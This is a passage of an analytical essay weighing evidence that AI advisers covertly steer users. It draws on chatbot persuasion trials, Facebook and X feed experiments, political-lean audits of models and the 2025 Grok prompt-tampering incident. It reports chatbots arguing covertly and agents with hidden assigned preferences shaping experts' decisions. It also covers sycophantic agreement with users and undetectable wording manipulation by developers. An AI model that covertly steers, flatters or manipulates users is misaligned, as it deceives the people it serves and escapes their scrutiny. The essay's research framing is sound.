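Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested unnoticed influence over two months of ordinary use, and opinion barely changed. This is the hardest evidence to reconcile with the wrong-channel argument, which holds that persuasion studies test open debate in a single sitting, whereas an AI adviser's influence goes unnoticed and accumulates. The survey could also detect framing effects, since a change in how people weighed the considerations would have shown up in their overall attitude to the policy.

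### Why opinion barely moved

The average effect depends on how often the policy came up, how much each exchange shifted people and how much of the shift lasted until the survey:

average effect = exchanges per person × effect of each exchange × share that lasts

A few strong covert exchanges or many weak ones could produce the same average. If one participant in ten had a single covert exchange that worked as well as the open conversation, and the others had none, the average would be 0.036. If everyone had one covert exchange a week and forgot nothing, each exchange would have shifted opinion by only about 0.004.

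Other experiments make the second case look less likely. Costello and colleagues found that an AI told to inform people changed their beliefs about as much as one told to persuade them. In the co-writing experiments, a slant that most users didn't notice shifted opinions by about 0.2 standard deviations in a few minutes. So an argument seems to keep its effect when its aim is hidden, at least when people are certain to encounter it. Rare exposure is therefore the more likely explanation, though an aside in an answer about something else is presumably also weaker than a whole conversation about the policy.

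Forgetting probably contributed too, since the effect of a covert argument in the first week had to last until the survey. But forgetting can't explain the whole gap. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, about 40% of a conversation's effect remained after a month. If the effect of the open conversation in the eight-week study faded at that rate, it would be about 0.14 after one month and just under 0.06 after two, which is still larger than the covert effect.

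Demand effects could have widened the gap, because people who didn't notice the covert arguing had no cue about which answer the researchers might want.

The experiment was also a hard test because the chatbot always argued against a view the person already held. Forethought worries more about people with weak initial views, and Klapper likewise made an exception for new issues. A chatbot that gave people their first impression of a policy might have influenced them more.

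### How often people ask about politics

Skeptics can answer that rare exposure is a result of the experiment rather than a flaw in it. The researchers let the policy come up as often as it naturally would. If it seldom came up, a company that wanted to steer its users on that policy would also have few chances to do so. An estimate based only on people who discussed the policy would overstate the danger to everyone else.

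This is a milder form of the reception problem that Chen and colleagues described for campaign chatbots. An AI adviser already has users, but they may spend two months asking about lease agreements and chicken recipes. The effect of covert arguing in ordinary use is therefore limited by how much attention users happen to give the topic.

Figures on how Americans use chatbots fit this account. The Pew survey that McQue cites implies that roughly a fifth of adults use chatbots to search for information. Only some of their searches are about politics, and fewer still are about any particular economic policy.

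Interest probably rises before an election. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes chatbots as an increasingly important source of political information. In the last days before the 2026 midterms, CITP researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states ask the same questions from their own accounts about Senate candidates, the current administration, local election news and how to vote. Each person asked them twice with ChatGPT's memory of past conversations on and twice with it off, to show how personal history affects the answers. Because the researchers assigned the questions, the audit can't show how often voters raise such questions unprompted.

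Averages for the whole public also don't show which people ask about one subject constantly. A city official working on traffic may discuss congestion charges with an assistant every week for months. Rare exposure is a good reason to doubt that covert arguing would move national opinion on one policy, but it applies much less to the people who draft that policy.

Exposure also looks rarer when researchers follow a single issue. Someone who never mentions the policy in the experiment may still ask about schools, medical treatment or a contract. If an assistant leaned one way on all of these, most users would often encounter some of its leanings. Skeptics could fairly reply that the effect on each subject might be just as small as in the experiment, and that a developer has no motive to steer people on most of these subjects. The second objection applies less to accidental defaults, which need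 no motive.

### Influence the survey would miss

The control group did not go without AI. Its members used an unmodified chatbot, which had defaults of its own, and the covert version presumably shared most of them. When the researchers subtracted one group's average from the other's, any influence the two chatbots had in common cancelled out:

(shared defaults + covert arguing) − shared defaults = covert arguing

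The experiment therefore measured the effect of adding covert arguments to an assistant, not how far the ordinary assistant was already steering its users. To measure that, researchers would have to compare assistants with different defaults or include a group with no assistant.

The chatbot also had little opportunity to set an agenda, because it waited for users to raise the policy. To test agenda-setting, researchers could have the assistant raise the policy itself, perhaps as an example when people asked about loosely related subjects, and later ask those people which problems the country should deal with first. To test influence over options, they could vary which remedies the assistant listed for a problem and record which ones people went on to consider.

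A survey of attitudes would also miss changes in what people wrote with the chatbot, which in the co-writing experiments were larger than the changes in their opinions. And it would miss choices people made on the chatbot's advice, unless those choices involved the policy in question.

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin reported an experiment on such choices with a very different result. They recruited 50 specialists in causal inference (working out from data what effect a policy or treatment has had). The specialists analysed a dataset with an AI agent that could write code, then recommended whether to roll out or discontinue a policy.

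The analysis involved four decisions on which experts could reasonably disagree. For each one, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for that option. The specialists did not know that anyone had assigned the agent a preference. They chose the option it favoured 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. If the coin flips had gone the other way, about 72% of their decisions would have been different.

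These four decisions also seem to have affected the policy advice. The agent's assigned preferences on them were enough to predict 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it deserves less confidence. The agent also had a randomly assigned preference on the recommendation itself, but the direct effect of that preference was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

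Afterwards, more than half of the specialists rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's points, sometimes nearly word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. If a council asked the city official why the traffic memo used the criteria it did, the official might present the assistant's reasons as their own.

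The study was small and covered one task, and people may defer more readily in an experiment than in work that carries their name. The agent also argued its case openly, so the specialists could have rejected it. They may have sensibly seen no reason to spend effort resisting when both options were acceptable, but the agent's arbitrary preferences still determined most of the analysis.

The results differ from those of the eight-week experiment because the specialists encountered the agent's preference at every decision and probably had no settled view on most of the choices. Participants in the eight-week study already had a view on the policy and may hardly have discussed it. So an AI adviser could have little influence over a user's politics but a great deal over the details of their work. Gorodnichenko and Heil similarly found that AI advice changed household spending but left people's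 understanding of inflation largely unchanged.

### Three months of altered Facebook feeds

Researchers have much more experience with field experiments on social media feeds, where an algorithm usually chooses and orders the posts. The algorithm influences what people see, much as a news editor does, without arguing for anything. Feed experiments are therefore a closer parallel to agenda-setting than an experiment with covert arguments is.

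The largest set of field experiments took place during the 2020 American election. UT Austin News' *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) describes how academics led by Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. In three experiments, the teams altered the feeds of consenting users for three months. Meta could not censor the findings.

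*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), the best known of these experiments, replaced people's usual Facebook or Instagram feed with one that showed the newest posts first. This substantially changed what they saw. On both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language and more content from moderate friends. They also spent much less time on the platforms. But the new feed did not significantly change their polarisation, political knowledge or other key attitudes.

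*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a companion experiment that cut the content 23,377 Facebook users saw from like-minded sources by about a third. This had no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including users' opinions of the candidates. The third experiment removed reshared posts, and political attitudes again did not change.

These results support the skeptics' view and suggest that the eight-week chatbot study was not a fluke. The explanation may also be similar. Political news and information made up only a small fraction of what Facebook users saw, so even a large change to a feed's political content left most of the feed unchanged. Stroud and Tucker suggest other possible reasons: three months may have been too short, the platforms had already been around for many years, and users had other sources of information.

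The experiments have two limitations that matter for AI advisers. They concentrated on polarisation, knowledge and opinions of candidates, all of which can stay the same when a person changes their mind about which issues matter most. They also altered the feeds of some users while everyone else kept the old algorithm. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out that an algorithm can influence people indirectly, by rewarding certain kinds of posts and so changing what others write. Someone with a chronological feed still reads posts by people who have learned what the algorithm promotes. Similarly, giving one official a different assistant would not remove the ordinary assistant's influence from memos that colleagues had written with it.

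A narrower change to the feed did have an effect. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X that raised or lowered the visibility of posts expressing hostility between the parties. After a week, people's feelings towards the other party had changed by about as much as they normally do in three years. The researchers measured this the day after the experiment ended, so the change may have been brief. But the result suggests that the Meta experiments found little partly because they reordered many kinds of content at once, and the effects may have offset one another.

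### Did X's algorithm change people's priorities?

The strongest evidence that an algorithm can set an agenda during ordinary use comes from another experiment on X, which Germain Gauthier, Roland Hodler, Philine Widmer and Ekaterina Zhuravskaya published in *Nature* in February 2026. Costa's *Does X's Algorithm Push Politics to the Right?* recounts how they paid nearly 5,000 active American users to stick to one of two feeds for seven weeks in 2023. The "For You" feed shows posts that the algorithm selects, including some from accounts the user doesn't follow. The "Following" feed shows only posts from accounts the user follows, newest first. The researchers worked without X's cooperation.

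People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as inflation, immigration and crime, which is an agenda effect. They also became more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and to take pro-Kremlin positions on the war in Ukraine. The shifts were about 0.1 standard deviations on several measures. Their party identification and hostility towards the other side did not change.

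Researchers who asked only about party loyalty and hostility would have found no effect, just as the Fox-to-CNN experiment would have seemed to fail if it had measured only votes. This partly supports the wrong-channel argument, but opinions about Trump and Ukraine also moved, so an ordinary attitude survey on those subjects would have caught part of the algorithm's influence.

It is also hard to tell how much of the change in priorities came from agenda-setting alone. The team examined more than 260,000 posts and found that the algorithm promoted conservative content and political activists and demoted traditional news outlets. Users may therefore have seen more about immigration, but they also saw more people arguing a conservative case. Someone persuaded by those arguments might well name immigration as a priority. To separate agenda-setting from persuasion, an experiment would have to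 increase the number of posts on a subject while keeping the balance of opinion the same.

The algorithm seems to have influenced people who were already receptive the most. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), journalism professor Ramón Salaverría notes that liberals moved relatively little, while conservatives and independents moved further to the right. This resembles Gabriel Lenz's finding that voters often respond to a campaign by adopting their own side's position.

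Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist quoted in the same article, thinks the algorithm was optimising for attention and that its political effect was a by-product. If he is right, X's feed is a good example of an accidental default. A system that promotes whatever holds people's attention will favour one side whenever that side's posts are more engaging, even if its designers did not intend to move anyone to the right.

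The experiment also gives a reason to interpret Meta's results cautiously. Participants who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their views. University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026) attributes this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts continued to appear after the algorithm was off. The Meta experiment with chronological feeds only tested switching the algorithm off, so its null result is compatible with the algorithm having influenced people earlier, in ways that three months without it did not undo.

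X in 2023 was an unusually political platform, and all the participants were active users, so the same change might have less effect on people who open the app once a week. The feed also showed people political posts they had not asked for, whereas an AI adviser mostly responds to questions. We therefore cannot use the effect of 0.1 standard deviations on X to estimate the size of an adviser's effect.

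The finding about followed accounts may apply better to AI advisers. Officials who use an AI adviser also keep some of what it gives them, such as a template for memos or a list of criteria for judging contracts. If the city replaced the adviser, its staff might go on using the old template for years. An experiment that gave half of them a new adviser for eight weeks could then find no difference in their memos, even though the old adviser had already influenced them.

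## Small shifts shared by many users, and whether hidden influence can be tested

Most effects researchers have found in ordinary use are too small for one person to notice. People who worry about AI advisers reply that a small effect could still matter if millions of users share it. The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on the effect pointing the same way for everyone, which is harder to establish.

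### Why a shared shift doesn't average out

Suppose 10,000 officials each judge whether a congestion charge would suit their town. One has just sat in a traffic jam and another has a cousin who drives a taxi, so they err in different directions and the errors mostly cancel. If people err independently, the average of n judgements typically misses by

standard error = standard deviation ÷ √n

For 10,000 officials, that is a hundredth of the standard deviation between individuals.

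Now suppose the officials all consult the same adviser, and it shifts each of them by 0.034 standard deviations, as eight weeks of covert arguing did. No official could notice so small a change in their own thinking. But because everyone shifts by the same amount in the same direction, the average also moves by the full 0.034, which is 3.4 standard errors and far more than chance would normally produce.

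On a yes-or-no question that splits the officials evenly, the shift would change the decision in roughly 136 of the 10,000 towns. A shift of 0.2, about the size seen in people who wrote with a heavily slanted assistant, would change it in about 800.

The effect can be much larger when many people vote on one question. If opinion starts out evenly divided and people decide independently, these are the chances that a majority backs the side the adviser favours:

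| Number of voters | No shift | Shift of 0.034 | Shift of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 50% | 53% | 69% |
| 101 | 50% | 61% | 95% |
| 1,001 | 50% | 80% | over 99% |
| 10,001 | 50% | over 99% | over 99% |

Naaman, who worked on both co-writing studies, has applied this reasoning to elections. In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, he says that to flip one, "you only need 20,000 people in Pennsylvania". The number is realistic, since Donald Trump won Pennsylvania in 2016 by about 44,000 votes out of some 6 million. If just over 22,000 people had switched sides, they would have reversed the state's result, though not the national one.

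But an adviser can only move people who ask it about the election. CITP cites surveys in which 8% to 40% of American adults, depending on the question, said they had used AI for election information. At 8%, 4 to 5 in every 100 of those users would have had to switch, which would take a shift of about 0.11 standard deviations on an evenly divided question. At 40%, a shift of about 0.02 would have been enough. Both estimates of the shift are probably too low, because most voters are firmly attached to a party and few are close to switching.

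### Reliable but perhaps unimportant

In a large enough sample, almost any effect will be many standard errors from zero, so we can conclude from the 3.4 that the shift is real, but not that it matters. If 52% of voters oppose the charge, it still fails after a shift of 1.4 points. Most decisions are not close enough for such a shift to change the result, and when one is, many other small things could also have changed it.

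The calculation also exaggerates how well ordinary errors cancel. Officials read the same newspapers and hear the same speeches, so their errors are related. If any two officials' errors have a correlation of ρ, the average typically misses by

standard deviation × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n)

For 10,000 officials, a correlation of only 0.01 between their views raises the typical swing in their average view from 0.01 to about 0.1 standard deviations. A shift of 0.034 is then a third the size of the swings that news and fashion already cause, which is a good reason not to panic about any single vote.

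This is less reassuring over the long run. A scandal may turn people against congestion charges this year, and a success in another city may win them over the next. Such swings partly cancel out over many decisions, but a default that always leans one way does not, so it would show up in the overall pattern even if it rarely settled any one decision.

Applying the 0.034 figure to a whole population has a more basic problem. The chatbot in that experiment always argued against people's existing views, so it pushed supporters of the policy one way and opponents the other. If the two groups had been the same size, average opinion would hardly have changed.

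### Agreement with users and rival products

A shared shift gives a developer control only if the default leans the same way for most users, the developer can choose that direction, and the lean persists despite anything users and competitors do to change it.

Because assistants tend to agree with each user, they are less likely to push all users in the same direction. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that chatbots endorse people's opinions almost 50% more than humans do, and that people trust and prefer chatbots that behave this way. A developer who wanted to push everyone in one direction would therefore have to give up some of the agreement that keeps customers.

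CITP measured how much ChatGPT adjusts its political answers to the user. Two AI judges rated each answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side), without knowing whether ChatGPT had used its memory of earlier conversations. With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by 0.10 standard deviations, or a little under 0.1 points on the judges' scale. The difference seemed to come from what the answers emphasised, since the sources and tone hardly changed.

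This adjustment is too small to cancel a strong lean shared across users. If ChatGPT's answers leaned half a point towards the Democrats on average, an adjustment of this size would still leave answers leaning towards the Democrats, by about 0.6 points for Democratic users and 0.4 for Republican users. Some individual answers differed much more. One Democrat in Michigan, who cared most about protecting democracy, got an answer about the Senate race that was rated 0 with memory off and one rated −3 with memory on. The results are preliminary, and ChatGPT's answers also vary by chance, so single cases like this are weak evidence.

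Ghosh and colleagues propose that assistants show users several personas with different perspectives side by side, instead of one authoritative voice. That might help with emphasis, but it would do less for omissions, because one model would usually write for all the personas. If that model seldom brings up congestion charges, all the personas might leave them out.

Users can also tell an assistant what they want. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden had six models write just over 148,000 texts about 107 political issues before the country's 2026 election. The models largely complied when asked to argue for or against a proposal, according to the university's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). But being able to request a side doesn't help an official who asks an open question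 about traffic.

Competition limits a developer in a different way. If 60% of people use an assistant that shifts them by 0.1 standard deviations in one direction, and 40% use one that shifts them as much in the other, the average shift is only 0.02. Rivals offset each other only to the extent that their products lean in different directions.

Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, tested this on 19 models from the United States, China, Europe, Russia and the Middle East. They asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, without revealing what they were looking for. In a fresh conversation, they asked the same model how favourable its description was. Asking for descriptions is closer to ordinary use than giving a model a political questionnaire.

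Models differed by region and by company. Among American models, Google's Gemini rated figures associated with inclusion and sustainability more favorably, while xAI's Grok favored those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini. The same model also gave different assessments in different languages, so even one company's default slant was not the same for all users.

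Those models are now old, and despite their paper's title, Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify what caused the differences. They think variety among models may be healthy, but they worry that one or a few models could come to dominate a language or region and shift what people there typically write.

Audits of newer models have produced conflicting results. In the Swedish study, GPT wrote mostly neutral and balanced texts, and only Grok stood out, doing so on migration, crime and gender. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, put American political questions to the models for the *Washington Post*. The model behind ChatGPT answered nearly all of them with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides more than 90% of the time. Even Grok cited left-leaning arguments more often than right-leaning ones on average.

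Convovo, a research and design studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, got a different result when it told models to name a candidate in 479 American elections. *AI也有政黨傾向？*, a Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), gives the counts. When GPT-6.1 chose a major-party candidate, it chose the Democrat 97% of the time, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican 92% of the time. These percentages exclude refusals, which made up more than a fifth of each model's answers. When the researchers listed the candidates and turned off web search, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races.

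An OpenAI spokesperson pointed out to reporters that the consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer Convovo's question, according to Сизов (2026) in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. Parikh replied that a hidden lean could still appear in less direct answers, such as those about which issues a voter should consider most important. That would be agenda-setting, but forcing a model to pick a candidate is a poor way to measure it.

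These audits used different tasks, countries and model versions, so they don't establish how any assistant leans in general. They suggest that competition offers uneven protection. If people made Grok and GPT choose a candidate, the two would pull voters in different directions. But most models leaned the same way on the *Washington Post*'s questions, so switching between those models would not restore the missing arguments.

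### Can a developer choose the direction?

Early on 14 May 2025, someone changed the hidden instructions for Grok's replies on X. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes how, for a few hours, Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, even in reply to a baseball podcast's question about a player's statistics. According to SpaceDaily, Grok told one user that its creators at xAI had instructed it to address the topic.

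xAI blamed an unauthorised modification. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports the company's admission that somebody had got round its review process for such changes. xAI had given the same explanation for an incident in February, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes, and it now published Grok's instructions online.

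One person with access could therefore change overnight what an assistant raised with many people. But the steering was crude, and users noticed it within hours because it appeared in answers about baseball. No evidence suggests that it persuaded anyone. In July, after further changes, Grok started calling itself "MechaHitler" and xAI withdrew a directive. In *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that language models don't precisely understand their hidden instructions.

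This gives skeptics only a little comfort. The public learns only about the attempts that somebody notices, so we can't infer from the Grok incidents how often subtler ones succeed. An instruction to list congestion charges last would be harder to notice, because it would produce no strange remarks like Grok's about baseball. Most advice is also private, unlike Grok's replies on X. The Swedish researchers also saw a more lasting lean in Grok. Moa Johansson, one of the team, connected it to Elon Musk's stated wish for the model to reflect his own views.

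Steering users precisely may be harder than nudging them in a general direction. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) models a sender who knows how each frame changes a listener's beliefs and wants the frame that leads to the best action for the sender. If the sender can change only the frame, not the information revealed, finding even an approximately best frame is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every such problem efficiently.

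Small mistakes can also have large consequences. Suppose an official will recommend the charge only if its chance of success seems to be at least 50%. A frame meant to produce an estimate of 51% fails if it produces 49%. But the mathematics concerns the hardest cases and the best possible frame. A developer with millions of users could settle for a frame that works slightly more often than the alternative.

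Outsiders would also struggle to prove who was responsible for a slant in a model's wording. Camargo (2026), in *The Invisible Editorial Layer*, points out that a company can alter a model's choice of words as it writes, without retraining it or adding any instruction. Suppose a model would call a congestion charge a "fee" 40% of the time and an "investment" 60%. If the company multiplies the first probability by 1.75 and halves the second, users will see "fee" 70% of the time. They would see the same thing from a model that had learned that wording in training.

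Camargo proves that an auditor who sees only the answers cannot tell such systems apart. To find the cause, the auditor would need inside access or a technical guarantee of which software produced the answer. This makes it very hard to blame a developer but much less hard to measure influence, because the word "fee" has the same effect on the official whatever caused the system to use it.

### Power over what nobody decides

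Skeptics can fairly ask whether any evidence would count against the claim that AI advisers influence users in ways that users don't notice and opinion surveys don't detect. Political scientists had this argument about power in American cities in the 1960s.

In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions made openly in New Haven, on matters such as urban renewal, and recorded whose proposals won. Different people won on different issues, and Dahl concluded that no single elite ran the city.

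Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that Dahl had described only one of power's two faces. The other is the ability to keep a threatening issue from coming up for decision. New Haven's business leaders had not opposed the mayor's renewal plans. This might mean that they had little power, or that the mayor proposed only what they would accept. In *Decisions and Nondecisions* (1963), Bachrach and Baratz called the second face "nondecision-making", the practice of limiting decisions to safe issues by manipulating a community's values, myths and procedures.

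Bachrach and Baratz looked for people with grievances that the system had shut out. Lukes (2021), in *Power*, whose central essay first appeared in 1974, went further and argued that power can also shape what people want, so that they never form a grievance. He called preventing conflict in this way the "most effective and insidious use of power".

An experiment that tests whether an adviser changed an official's mind about the congestion charge resembles Dahl's method. Bachrach and Baratz would ask why the memo left out the charge, and Lukes would ask why the official came to see traffic only in terms of cost and speed.

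Dahl's defenders replied that such claims were impossible to disprove. Nelson Polsby complained in 1963 that if people's behaviour counts as evidence only when it fits the theory, the theory is no longer empirical. Merelman, in *On the Neo-Elitist Critique of Community Power* (1968), cited the philosopher Karl Popper's test that evidence must be able to contradict a scientific theory. Bachrach and Baratz conceded that if everyone appears content, an observer cannot tell whether their agreement is genuine or enforced.

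Wolfinger (1971) made the most practical objection in *Nondecisions and the Study of Local Politics*. Nobody, including the people who introduced the idea, had explicitly researched nondecisions, because the necessary data were hard or impossible to get. The concept had also grown to cover almost anything. For example, Bachrach and Baratz counted a Baltimore business association's support for racial integration as a nondecision, on the grounds that it deepened a split between moderate and militant black residents.

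The theory of latent influence could also become impossible to test. If a one-sided answer counts as steering and a balanced one counts as steering towards the centre, no answer could count against the theory. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) makes a related criticism, that Bachrach and Baratz fail to separate covert control from a bias built into the system as a whole. People who write about AI advisers similarly need to distinguish a developer who hides an option from a model that leaves it out because few people have written about it.

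Lukes maintained that claims about hidden power rest on hypotheses that evidence can refute, and comparing places is one way to test them. In 1971 Matthew Crenson published a study of why some American cities had ignored air pollution. East Chicago, Indiana, acted against it in 1949, but neighbouring Gary, which had similar steelworks and smoke, waited until 1962. Crenson attributed the delay to the dominance of one company, U.S. Steel, which hardly had to say anything to keep the subject off the agenda. East Chicago provided evidence of what Gary might have done without that dominance. But the comparison was not a randomised experiment, and the cities may have differed in other ways that mattered.

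### What would count against the claim

Researchers can assign AI advisers at random, which Crenson could not do with steel companies. If half of a group of officials had an assistant that leaves out congestion charges, researchers could observe the effect of this otherwise unobservable omission by comparing how many memos from each half mention a charge.

Researchers can also record the defaults themselves, whereas nobody could keep a comparable record of the subjects that New Haven's businessmen preferred not to discuss. CITP had participants install a browser extension that saved ChatGPT's replies from their accounts, after the participants had checked the replies for personal details. Voting Monitor's *2026 Senate Toss-Ups* asks consumer AI products about American elections every day and has collected 274,931 responses.

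People who believe in latent influence can therefore say in advance which results would prove them wrong. The claim would lose much of its force if large randomised experiments found that:

- officials whose assistant leaves out the congestion charge mention it in their memos about as often as officials whose assistant suggests it;
- the memos differ, but councils consider the same options anyway because colleagues or residents supply what is missing;
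- the difference disappears once officials have used their assistant for a few months and learned to ask for alternatives;
- cities that switch to another developer's assistant, on dates set by lottery, go on judging contracts by the same criteria even though the two assistants suggest different ones;
- people who spend months with assistants that stress different considerations still give the same reasons for their decisions.

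If the second result occurred, agenda-setting would still describe what happens to a memo, but most of the reason to worry about it would be gone. The fourth result would need careful interpretation, because officials may keep using templates they got from the old assistant.

A small study that finds no difference wouldn't rule out hidden influence. Researchers should decide beforehand what size of difference would be too small to matter. If about 30% of memos normally mention a congestion charge, they would need around 1,800 memos in each group to measure the difference to within 3 percentage points. Larger effects would take far fewer memos to detect, and about 300 in each group would usually reveal a drop from 30% to 20%.

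Shifts in opinion can require far more people. A common rule of thumb for comparing two groups is

people needed in each group ≈ 16 ÷ (effect in standard deviations)²

This gives 400 people for an effect of 0.2 and about 14,000 for an effect of 0.034. Asking participants for their views beforehand can reduce these numbers considerably, but few universities could run a study of that size for months. Developers easily could, because they already have the users and can change the defaults, but they may be reluctant to publish what they find.

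Randomisation can show that two defaults lead to different memos, but not which memo is distorted. Lukes needed a theory of people's real interests to make that judgement. A modest substitute would be to show officials both lists of options after they finish and ask whether they would have wanted the longer one.

Researchers also have to think of an option before they can test what happens when an assistant omits it. If they haven't thought of a remedy for traffic and no assistant has suggested it, no experiment will show that it is missing. Claims about such omissions remain as hard to test as Wolfinger said, and they deserve little weight in an argument about what AI advisers do.
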